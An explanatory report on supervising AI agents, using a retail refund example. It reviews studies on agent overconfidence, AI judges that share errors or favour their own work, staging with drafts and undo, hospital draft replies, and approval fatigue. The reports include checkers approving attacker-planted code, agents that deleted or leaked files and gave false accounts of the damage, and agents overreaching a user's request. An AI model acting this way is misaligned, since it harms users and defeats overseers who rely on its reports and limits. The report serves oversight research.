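The cheapest approach would be to ask the agent how sure it is of each refund and send the doubtful ones to a clerk. This works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, a property called discrimination.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent then reviewed each result, using the same model that had produced it, and estimated the chance that the result was right.

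| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The discrimination scores matter more than the inflated estimates, because lowering every estimate by the same amount wouldn't change which refunds look most doubtful. All three scores are close to 0.5, which is what guessing would give. If discrimination is 0.5 and the retailer sends a clerk the 200 refunds with the lowest confidence out of 1,000, the clerk sees about 20 of the 100 errors, the same as if the refunds were picked at random. At 0.6, the clerk sees about 30, assuming the confidence estimates follow bell curves.

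Asking agents for their confidence earlier doesn't solve the problem. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its chances of success before starting, by 13 to 41 percentage points. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested long tasks and found that confidence predicted failure only weakly until near the end. Halfway through, agents averaged 77% confidence, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. A late warning can still stop a refund before the money goes out, but by then the agent has already done most of the work.

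Confidence is sometimes useful. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that most models could predict better than chance which short coding tasks they would solve. Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs rather than confirm that the work was right. Discrimination rose to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini but didn't improve for GPT, and each review cost about twice as much. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

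Training may help more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models when their confidence matched their results. The agents gave useful early warnings of failure and completed as many tasks as before, though the clearest results came from two text-based simulations. The agents mainly learned to predict which tasks they would fail, rather than which attempts at a given task would fail. A retailer could use those predictions to send the difficult kinds of refund straight to staff.

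### How well AI judges agree with people

An AI judge is a model that evaluates another model's work. How closely it agrees with people depends heavily on the question. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three low-cost models from 2026 with human ratings on 5,003 judgments. On yes-or-no checks of chemistry answers and health advice, the models agreed with people 70% to 80% of the time. When rating the level of learners' essays, they gave exactly the same rating as people only 14% to 30% of the time, whereas individual human raters matched the average of the other human raters 51% of the time.

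A judge can also agree with people fairly often and still add nothing. On one set of long answers, the three models agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time, while a rule that looked only at whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68%. On another set, giving every answer the same rating beat all three models. The retailer should compare its checker with one that approves everything, which would be right 90% of the time if 90% of its refunds are correct.

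AI judges can also favor their own work, as the models in Hong's test did. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a related problem when ten models rated single actions rather than choosing between two pieces of work. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when the same action appeared in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. Telling a model that it had written the code didn't have this effect, and giving it more time to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

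The retailer can easily remedy this by starting a new conversation for each check. It should also test the checker on work the agent has just produced. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker or absent when models rated examples written by people or other models, so a test on such examples can overstate how well an agent checks its own work.

### When the agent and the checker make the same mistake

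A new conversation doesn't help if the checker misunderstands the task in the same way as the agent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Models acting as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

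Suppose 60 of the agent's 100 wrong refunds come from misreading one policy clause, which the checker also misreads, and the other 40 are unrelated mistakes. The retailer tests the checker by adding mistakes like those 40 to correct refunds, and the checker catches 95% of them. The retailer therefore expects the checker to miss five of the 100 wrong refunds. Instead it misses 62, made up of all 60 that come from the clause and two of the others. A second checker that misreads the clause the same way would catch at most two of those 62.

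Less extreme overlap also reduces the benefit of a second checker. Let each checker miss a share q of errors, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share that both miss is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

With the middle threshold from the earlier example, q is 20%, and one checker misses 20 of the 100 errors.

| Correlation between misses | Errors both checkers miss | Extra errors the second one catches |
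|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.07 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.56 | 13 | 7 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

The two middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which AI judges picked the better of two answers. The correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, averaged 0.07. Picking the better answer is a different task from catching wrong refunds, so the table shows how much correlation matters rather than what a retailer should expect.

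For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main group of ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models together were equivalent to 1.4.

### Whether different models or outside records help

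Choosing a checker from a different family of models helps, at least among older models. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems. They measured a checker's benefit by how much higher the share of correct answers was among those it accepted than among all answers before checking. In the refund example, the middle threshold raises that share from 90% to 97.7%, a gain of 7.7 points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when another model from the same family checked them, and largest when the checker came from a different family. The more alike two models' answers were, the smaller the gain. Mathematical and logical problems benefited most.

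Using a model from a different supplier may no longer make a check independent enough. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as among Google's own Gemini models (0.40). Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation, but weak models also make more mistakes. On one dataset, a majority vote of six leading and five open-weight models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

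A checker with a different design also shared many of the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch used Jev, a fast model that returns probabilities instead of text, as a first stage that passed its least confident verdicts to an AI judge. The judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, but would have repeated only about half if their errors had been independent of Jev's. Even when the researchers chose the thresholds using the right answers, combining Jev with a judge was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. More expensive judges didn't improve on this. The combination saved money because Jev handled the easy cases for a fraction of the price.

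Outside records are more promising because they don't come from a model's reading of the case. Anthropic says it improved its checker against Apollo's attacks mainly by giving it more facts about the user's systems, such as whether code is going to a public or private destination. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a command could discard unsaved work, software first looks for any and passes the result to the checker. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from these facts.

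The retailer's checker could similarly look up whether the customer has already had a refund for the jacket and what the warehouse recorded when it arrived. But if the agent and the checker both misread the policy, the warehouse record won't reveal the mistake. To catch it, the retailer needs a set of past cases decided by experienced staff, including some for each clause whose outcome depends on that clause. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples like this to find out which errors the checkers share.

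### The case for automated checking and the case against

Automated checkers aren't subject to fatigue, and in Anthropic's trial the checker's block rate stayed the same however long a session lasted. Automated checkers are also cheap enough to use on everything. Jev made all 5,003 of Rao and Callison-Burch's judgments for about six cents, and the most expensive of the three low-cost judges cost about $20. A clerk spending 1.75 minutes on each judgment would take 146 hours and cost nearly $4,400.

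Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Anthropic examined programming sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those that used the checker. Because this wasn't an experiment, the two groups may have had different users and tasks. An AI model also graded the harm, and Anthropic sells the product. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

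However, a checker can make a firm more confident than it should be. Agreement among checkers looks like strong evidence even when they share a mistake. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, one system looked significantly better than another when each judge's vote was counted as separate evidence, but not when the test allowed for shared errors. A manager who sees two checkers approve nearly every refund may stop looking at the approved ones, and would then have no way to discover the misread clause.

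Having people check a modest random sample of the released cases guards against this. In the example of the misread clause, suppose the checker also escalates 5% of correct refunds. It then releases 917 refunds, of which 62 (6.8%) are wrong. A random sample of 100 would include about seven wrong refunds, and almost always at least one. A clerk can check the sample in about three hours, while checking all 917 would take nearly 27. The clerk has to read the policy clause rather than rely on the checker's reasons, which would repeat the misreading.

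## Preparing drafts instead of acting

Staging means holding an agent's action until something releases it. For example, an agent can fill in a refund, and the payment system can hold it for a clerk to edit, reject or release. A wrong refund is easier to fix at this point because the money hasn't gone out yet.

The agent must not be able to end the hold itself. If its account can release payments as well as prepare them, the retailer is relying on the agent to follow an instruction to wait. The payment system also has to check the facts again at release. Suppose the agent prepares a $60 refund on Monday, a colleague refunds the same customer by phone on Tuesday, and the clerk releases the agent's draft on Wednesday. Without a second check, the customer gets $120, even though the draft was correct when the agent wrote it.

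Staging also causes delay. The customer waits for the clerk, and an agent that needs the result of a held action must either stop or continue as if the action had happened.

### Drafts, previews, delays and undo

A firm can hold an action back in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody looks.

| Method | If nobody looks | Harm it can prevent | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
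| Draft email | Nothing goes out | Wrong or tactless messages | Late replies |
| Proposed code change | The live program stays as it is | Faulty code reaching users | Faults that tests and reviewers miss |
| Dry run | Nothing changes | Actions that affect more than intended | Effects that the preview leaves out |
| Delayed send | The action goes ahead | Mistakes that someone notices in time | Mistakes that come to light later |
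| Undo | The action has already happened | Permanent loss of data | Anything that happens before the reversal |

In a dry run, software lists what a command would do without doing it. If the agent is supposed to cancel 30 expired discount codes and the preview lists 3,000, a clerk can stop the command before it runs. The preview may be out of date by the time the real command runs, and not every program offers a dry run.

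A proposed code change is a complete working copy, so programmers can test it before merging it into the live program. They can also reverse the change after merging, but restoring the old code doesn't bring back customer records that the new code deleted.

A ten-minute delay on outgoing email helps an employee who realizes just after pressing send that they attached the wrong file. It helps much less when an unattended agent sends the email, because nobody has a reason to check it during those ten minutes.

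Undo works best when the firm controls everything the action changed. The retailer can restore a deleted price list from a copy, but to recover a refund sent to the wrong person, it needs that person or a bank to cooperate. Disclosure is even harder to undo. If the agent emails one customer's home address to another, the retailer can't make the recipient forget it, and the customer can't easily replace a home address the way the retailer can replace a leaked password.

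An agent can also disclose customer data before there is a draft to review, for example by typing a customer's name and complaint into an outside website while researching a reply. Staging the reply doesn't prevent this, so the firm has to limit what the agent can read and where it can send data.

### Agents that damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when programming agents act on a user's files without such a hold. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from the programming site GitHub. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

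Among the 207 reports of harm or attacks, agents wrongly changed files in 44%, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

Among the reports that made the outcome clear, the damage was at least partly permanent in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29%, and was easy to reverse in 31%. Among those that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account of what had happened in 11%.

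These percentages come from public reports, so they don't show how often agents damage files. People are probably more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, in which case 40% overstates how often damage is permanent.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that combines staging with undo. When an agent's command changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. It keeps a record of which version belongs at each location, so the agent sees its own changes and can continue working. At the end, the user gets a list of every file the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to discard the changes or commit them, which the agent can't do itself.

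YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can go back and try something else. Nobody can undo the reading of a password, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in places such as the home folder.

To test YoloFS, the researchers designed 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11.

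In the remaining three tasks, the agent detected the changes but classified them as normal. For example, one setup script replaced a project's settings with default values, and the agent treated the new settings as the expected result of an installation. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the test didn't measure whether users would. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot than they would be among hundreds of legitimate ones.

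On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and success rates were about the same. But these counts leave out the final review, because staging moved some of the user's work to the end of the session. The experiment doesn't show how long that review takes or how well people do it.

### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have much more experience with that final review. Many let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and since 2023 some have used AI models to draft the replies. At Stanford, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted each message into one of four categories, such as medications or test results. GPT-4 then drafted a reply from the message, parts of the patient's record and the last clinic note. Clinicians saw the message and the draft together, chose whether to start from the draft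 or a blank page, and had to send the reply themselves.

A system that drafts replies to patient messages is simpler than an agent that takes many steps, but the staging is the same. The early results, from 2023 and early 2024, are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 Stanford clinicians for five weeks. On average, clinicians used 20% of the available drafts, and their reply time didn't change significantly. Their mental workload scores nonetheless fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and they reported less exhaustion. Only 73 clinicians completed both surveys and there was no control group, so the improvement may have had other causes.

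The San Diego study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), had a stronger design. The researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 physicians who had none. Drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and the length of replies by 17.9%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but this could be due to chance. Before the trial, the volunteers typically spent about 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds writing, so the changes were roughly six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing.

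*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff in Colorado used 12% of 21,323 drafts. Eleven of the 12 nurses surveyed said they could reply more quickly, compared with 20 of the 43 physicians and other senior clinicians. The researchers suggest that physicians may receive the more complex messages. Only five of those 43 agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits. One draft declined a patient's holiday gift basket on the doctor's behalf, although the American Medical Association's ethics code permits some gifts.

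Clinicians at a Dutch hospital used drafts more often but still saved no time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 919 replies by 100 clinicians over 16 weeks in 2024. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of the replies, but in more than half of those cases they then replaced nearly all the text. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of the draft by a measure of matching words.

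| How the clinician replied | Reading, in seconds | Writing, in seconds | Total, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Kept more than a tenth of the draft | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Started from the draft but kept less | 54 | 100 | 171 |

(These are medians, so the parts don't add up to the totals.)

Replies took four seconds less than starting from a blank page when the clinician kept the draft, and 14 seconds longer when the clinician mostly discarded it. If those differences were reliable, clinicians would have to keep nearly four out of five drafts to avoid losing time overall, and they kept 43%. The differences are small, though, and the first could easily be due to chance. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, so the three groups may contain different kinds of message. Replies that kept the draft were longer, at 54 words compared with 34, which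 may or may not have given patients more useful information for the same amount of the doctor's time.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, many of which used invented or past messages instead of live ones. In one live study (Afshar and colleagues), clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In another (Yan and colleagues), 72% of clinicians thought the tool could reduce mental effort, but only 41% thought it could save time.

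*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of drafted replies and found low use, almost universal editing and inconsistent time savings. The reviews come from overlapping teams and cover many of the same pilots, so the second is only partly independent confirmation.

Better models haven't clearly solved the problem. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations at a rural health system, which concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI draft than writing a reply themselves. According to C4TBH's *ai drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*, drafts from models including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT often contained errors and unnecessary details and failed to ask relevant follow-up questions.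 An adapted method reduced the editing needed by 26%, according to Patient Care Online (2026). Because the researchers compared drafts with doctors' real replies, the study is better evidence of what the drafts got wrong than of how much time doctors would lose.

### How many errors doctors miss

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues suggests that doctors may miss mistakes in drafts even if they edit extensively. PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the problem, and only one physician addressed all four. Even so, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and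 75% called them safe to use.

The detection rate was about one-third. The study was small, and the physicians knew that no real patient would receive the replies, which may have made them less careful. They also had no history with the patients. The result doesn't show that drafts made the replies worse overall, because doctors also make mistakes when writing from scratch and the study had no comparison group that did so.

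Trials of diagnosis show more directly that wrong advice changes what doctors do. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomized trial in which physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o while making diagnoses. One group received advice with deliberate errors, and the other received advice without them (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All the physicians had training in AI and were free to ignore the advice.

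The newsletter AI-Rx reports that physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9%, while those given faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower overall and 18.3 points lower on naming the most likely diagnosis. Because both groups received advice, the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. In a separate simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong advice reduced accuracy below the baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

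Experience helps but isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
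|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment wasn't a randomized trial of a real product, and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. But each radiologist saw both right and wrong suggestions, so differences in skill can't explain the drop. Even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

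### Why a draft misleads its reader

Anchoring is psychologists' term for the influence a first answer has on a person's own judgment. A doctor who starts from a draft can just check whether anything looks wrong, instead of working out what the patient needs to know, as a blank page would require. If the draft is fluent and mostly right, the doctor will usually find nothing to correct.

A study by Chen and colleagues, included in the review by Hu and colleagues, fits this explanation. Six cancer specialists answered 100 invented patient messages with and without drafts by GPT-4, and their replies were more alike with the drafts. About 7% of the drafts would have posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. Greater consistency can be useful when a good draft reminds doctors of something worth including, but it also makes a mistake in the draft more likely to appear in several doctors'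 replies.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the reviewer sees no error in the text. Suppose a customer writes that her jacket's zip broke and cut her hand. The agent's draft apologizes for the zip, confirms a full refund and explains how to return the jacket. Every sentence is correct, so the clerk sends it, and nobody tells the product safety team about the injury. The clerk could have caught this by rereading the customer's message and listing what it required, but that is a large part of the work the draft was meant to save.

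The retailer could make the clerk choose between a full refund, a partial refund and a refusal before the draft appears. That would keep the draft from influencing the decision, though it would take extra time and wouldn't reveal the missing safety report. A list beside the reply of everything the customer raised would help the clerk notice omissions, but if the same model writes both, it may leave the injury out of both. These remedies are inferred from the explanation above, so the retailer would need to test them.

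### Notes drafted from recordings

In a second medical use of staging, software records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts the clinical note for the clinician to correct and approve. Unlike with a drafted reply, the clinician has just heard everything the note should contain.

*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of such systems and related documentation tools in dentistry and wider healthcare. According to figures cited in the review, 1.47% of sentences in drafted notes contained something invented, and 3.45% of transcript sentences contained relevant information that the note left out. If nobody corrected them, 44% of the invented sentences could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

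An invention is therefore more likely to be serious than an omission, but omissions can still account for more of the serious errors because a transcript is usually much longer than the note. Suppose each consultation produces a 200-sentence transcript and a 40-sentence note. At those rates, 100 notes would contain about 59 inventions, 26 of them serious, and 690 omissions, 115 of them serious. The actual ratio depends on the lengths of the transcripts and notes, and rates vary between products. When researchers ran several products on the same consultation, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent.

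Review catches many of these errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes made by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. One system covered in their paper changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. A clinician who had just given the instruction would probably notice the error, but a colleague reading the note a week later might not. In simulation studies, serious errors still survived review, and omissions were particularly hard to spot.

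The effect on time looks more encouraging for notes than for patient replies, but it is still uncertain. Most before-and-after studies found that clinicians spent less time on notes after adopting these systems, but few had a control group. In a trial that compared two products with usual care, only one did better, and the difference was modest. Clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Notes also tended to get longer, which shifts some of the work to whoever reads them next.

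In the largest survey across several sites, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. Most of the evidence on burnout is self-reported by people who knew they were trying a new tool. The improvement could be real even if the time savings are small, since correcting a note may be less tiring than writing one at the end of a long day.

### When a draft is worth having

These studies suggest that a draft helps most when the reviewer already knows the case. In the San Diego trial, one patient wrote about elbow pain, and the draft mentioned a possible x-ray. The physician knew that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury, so she kept only the opening sentence and advised an examination first. In another example, the draft offered to prescribe a higher dose of a drug. The physician was worried about side effects and asked for the patient's view instead. Somebody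 without that knowledge might have sent either draft unchanged.

For the retailer, this means sending a draft to the clerk who has been dealing with the customer, if there is one. Reviewers who are new to the case will either spend longer reading its history or rely more on the agent's account of it.

Reading and correcting the draft must also take less time than writing from scratch. Patient replies are a hard case because they are short. In the Dutch study, a reply written from scratch was typically 34 words, so most of the work was in understanding the message and deciding what to say rather than typing. A draft helps more when the writing itself is slow, as with a five-page claim against a supplier, provided the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct all the reasoning behind it. Drafts also seem more useful for routine questions. The Stanford group with the highest use was primary care's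 clinical pharmacists, at 44%, although there were only eight of them.

Reviewers should be able to see the errors that matter in the draft or in a record beside it. A clerk can see at a glance that an $80 refund exceeds a $60 order, but can't see that the agent failed to ask a question. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. If so, reviewers rely more heavily on a draft when its errors are hard to see.

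If a draft meets none of these conditions, staging may still be worth doing to prevent unattended mistakes, but the firm shouldn't expect it to save much labor. The firm should also use a realistic error-detection rate when it compares the cost of checking with the cost of doing the work by hand.

### From hospitals to other offices

Clerks, lawyers and accountants can anchor on fluent text and overlook what is missing from it, just as doctors can. The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over. Doctors have years of training, often know their patients and are personally responsible for what they send, which should make them better reviewers than a clerk who gets 300 unfamiliar refunds a day. But diagnosis often requires judgment with no answer to look up, while many office drafts contain amounts, dates and names that software can check before anyone reads them.

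The trials that measured time used GPT-4. A model from late 2026 should make fewer mistakes and need less editing, which would save more time. Reviewers wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of the errors that remain, since a reviewer who rarely finds an error has less reason to look for one.

The retailer can measure both effects on its own work. For two weeks, it could show clerks drafts for a random half of customer messages and record the total time per reply, including reading. It could also plant errors in some drafts and use software to intercept those replies before they reach customers. Half of the planted errors should be omissions, such as an unanswered question or an unreported injury. If clerks catch 90% of the wrong amounts but only 30% of the omissions, the retailer can use drafts for simple refund confirmations and have clerks write the replies to complicated complaints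 themselves.

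## Why people approve harmful actions, and what helps

Many staged actions take effect only after a person permits them at an approval gate, a point where the agent must wait for that permission. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval gates in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026. A gate protects the retailer only if the clerk rejects harmful requests.

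### What an approval gate asks of a person

Suppose the refund agent pauses and displays "Run refund_batch on group 14?" To answer well, the clerk has to understand that the command issues refunds, foresee that it will pay all 40 customers in the group, and notice that only one of them asked for a refund, but the prompt includes almost none of this information.

Approval prompts often show a command instead of its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. User approval played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of file damage and related weaknesses that Zhong and colleagues collected, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. In 80 reports, some of them already counted above, users had let the agent act without asking. The alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

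Comparing an action with the original request can be harder still, because the evidence may be several steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

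Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that to approve actions reliably, a person must judge each step as an expert would, keep track of the agent's plan and remember what it has already done. Agents produce this information faster than people can read it, and the person approving is usually also trying to do their own work.

### How harmless prompts wear down attention

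Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people have to approve many actions, most of them harmless. Suppose a clerk reviews refund requests, one in 200 is harmful, and a careful check takes 20 seconds. The clerk would average more than an hour of checking per harmful request. A clerk who approves every request without checking is right 199 times out of 200 and may never learn of the mistake.

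*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after a run of similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

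People also check some requests more carefully than others. About 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. That helps when a dangerous request looks dangerous, but it wouldn't help with the auditor's file. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so they may be less careful in practice.

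### Anthropic's trial and usage data

In a trial it published in August 2026, Anthropic observed people's approval decisions directly rather than asking about them. The 1,053 paid testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

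The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the checker let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, barely more than the checker alone.

People did worse in longer sessions. Even early in a session, before much fatigue could have set in, they stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared, so testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest.

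Data from ordinary use are consistent with this pattern but less conclusive. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. And people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because the plan is dangerous. Users also began a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

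Anthropic sells the product that did well in this trial. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about. Programmers protecting their own projects might read more carefully, but knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made the testers more careful than usual. The usage data didn't come from a randomized experiment, so differences between users or tasks could explain some of the gap between action prompts and plans.

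Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Another routine prompt would probably add little protection for these changes, since testers in the trial stopped only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed. A useful review would have to happen less often, take longer, and be done by someone who knows the system.

### When sending fewer requests works better

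A gate that sends more requests to a person can stop fewer harmful ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches this conclusion with a model in which each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The result doesn't come from observing reviewers, but the trial's figures show how it could happen.

Suppose the retailer's agents take 1,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. If a clerk has to approve them all, nearly every request comes after the fiftieth, when the detection rate is 5%, so the clerk stops about one harmful action every two days. If software instead sends the clerk only the 50 riskiest actions, including eight of the harmful ones, the detection rate is 17% and the clerk stops about 1.4 a day. This is nearly three times as many, but more than eight harmful actions a day still go through.

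Agent suppliers have drawn similar conclusions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a central weakness of these gates. Microsoft argued that agents should ask people to approve only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

### Yan's experiment with user-written rules

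Letting users decide permissions in advance seems like a good way to reduce prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included email, a trip to the airport and some purchases. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested.

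One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Members of the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

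| | Approving every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. They spent less time than the people asked to approve each action, but that difference could be due to chance.

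Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked, and then they often said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the time, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The clearest case is private information, which no task that day required. A "never" rule would have blocked two intrusions without hindering any task, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

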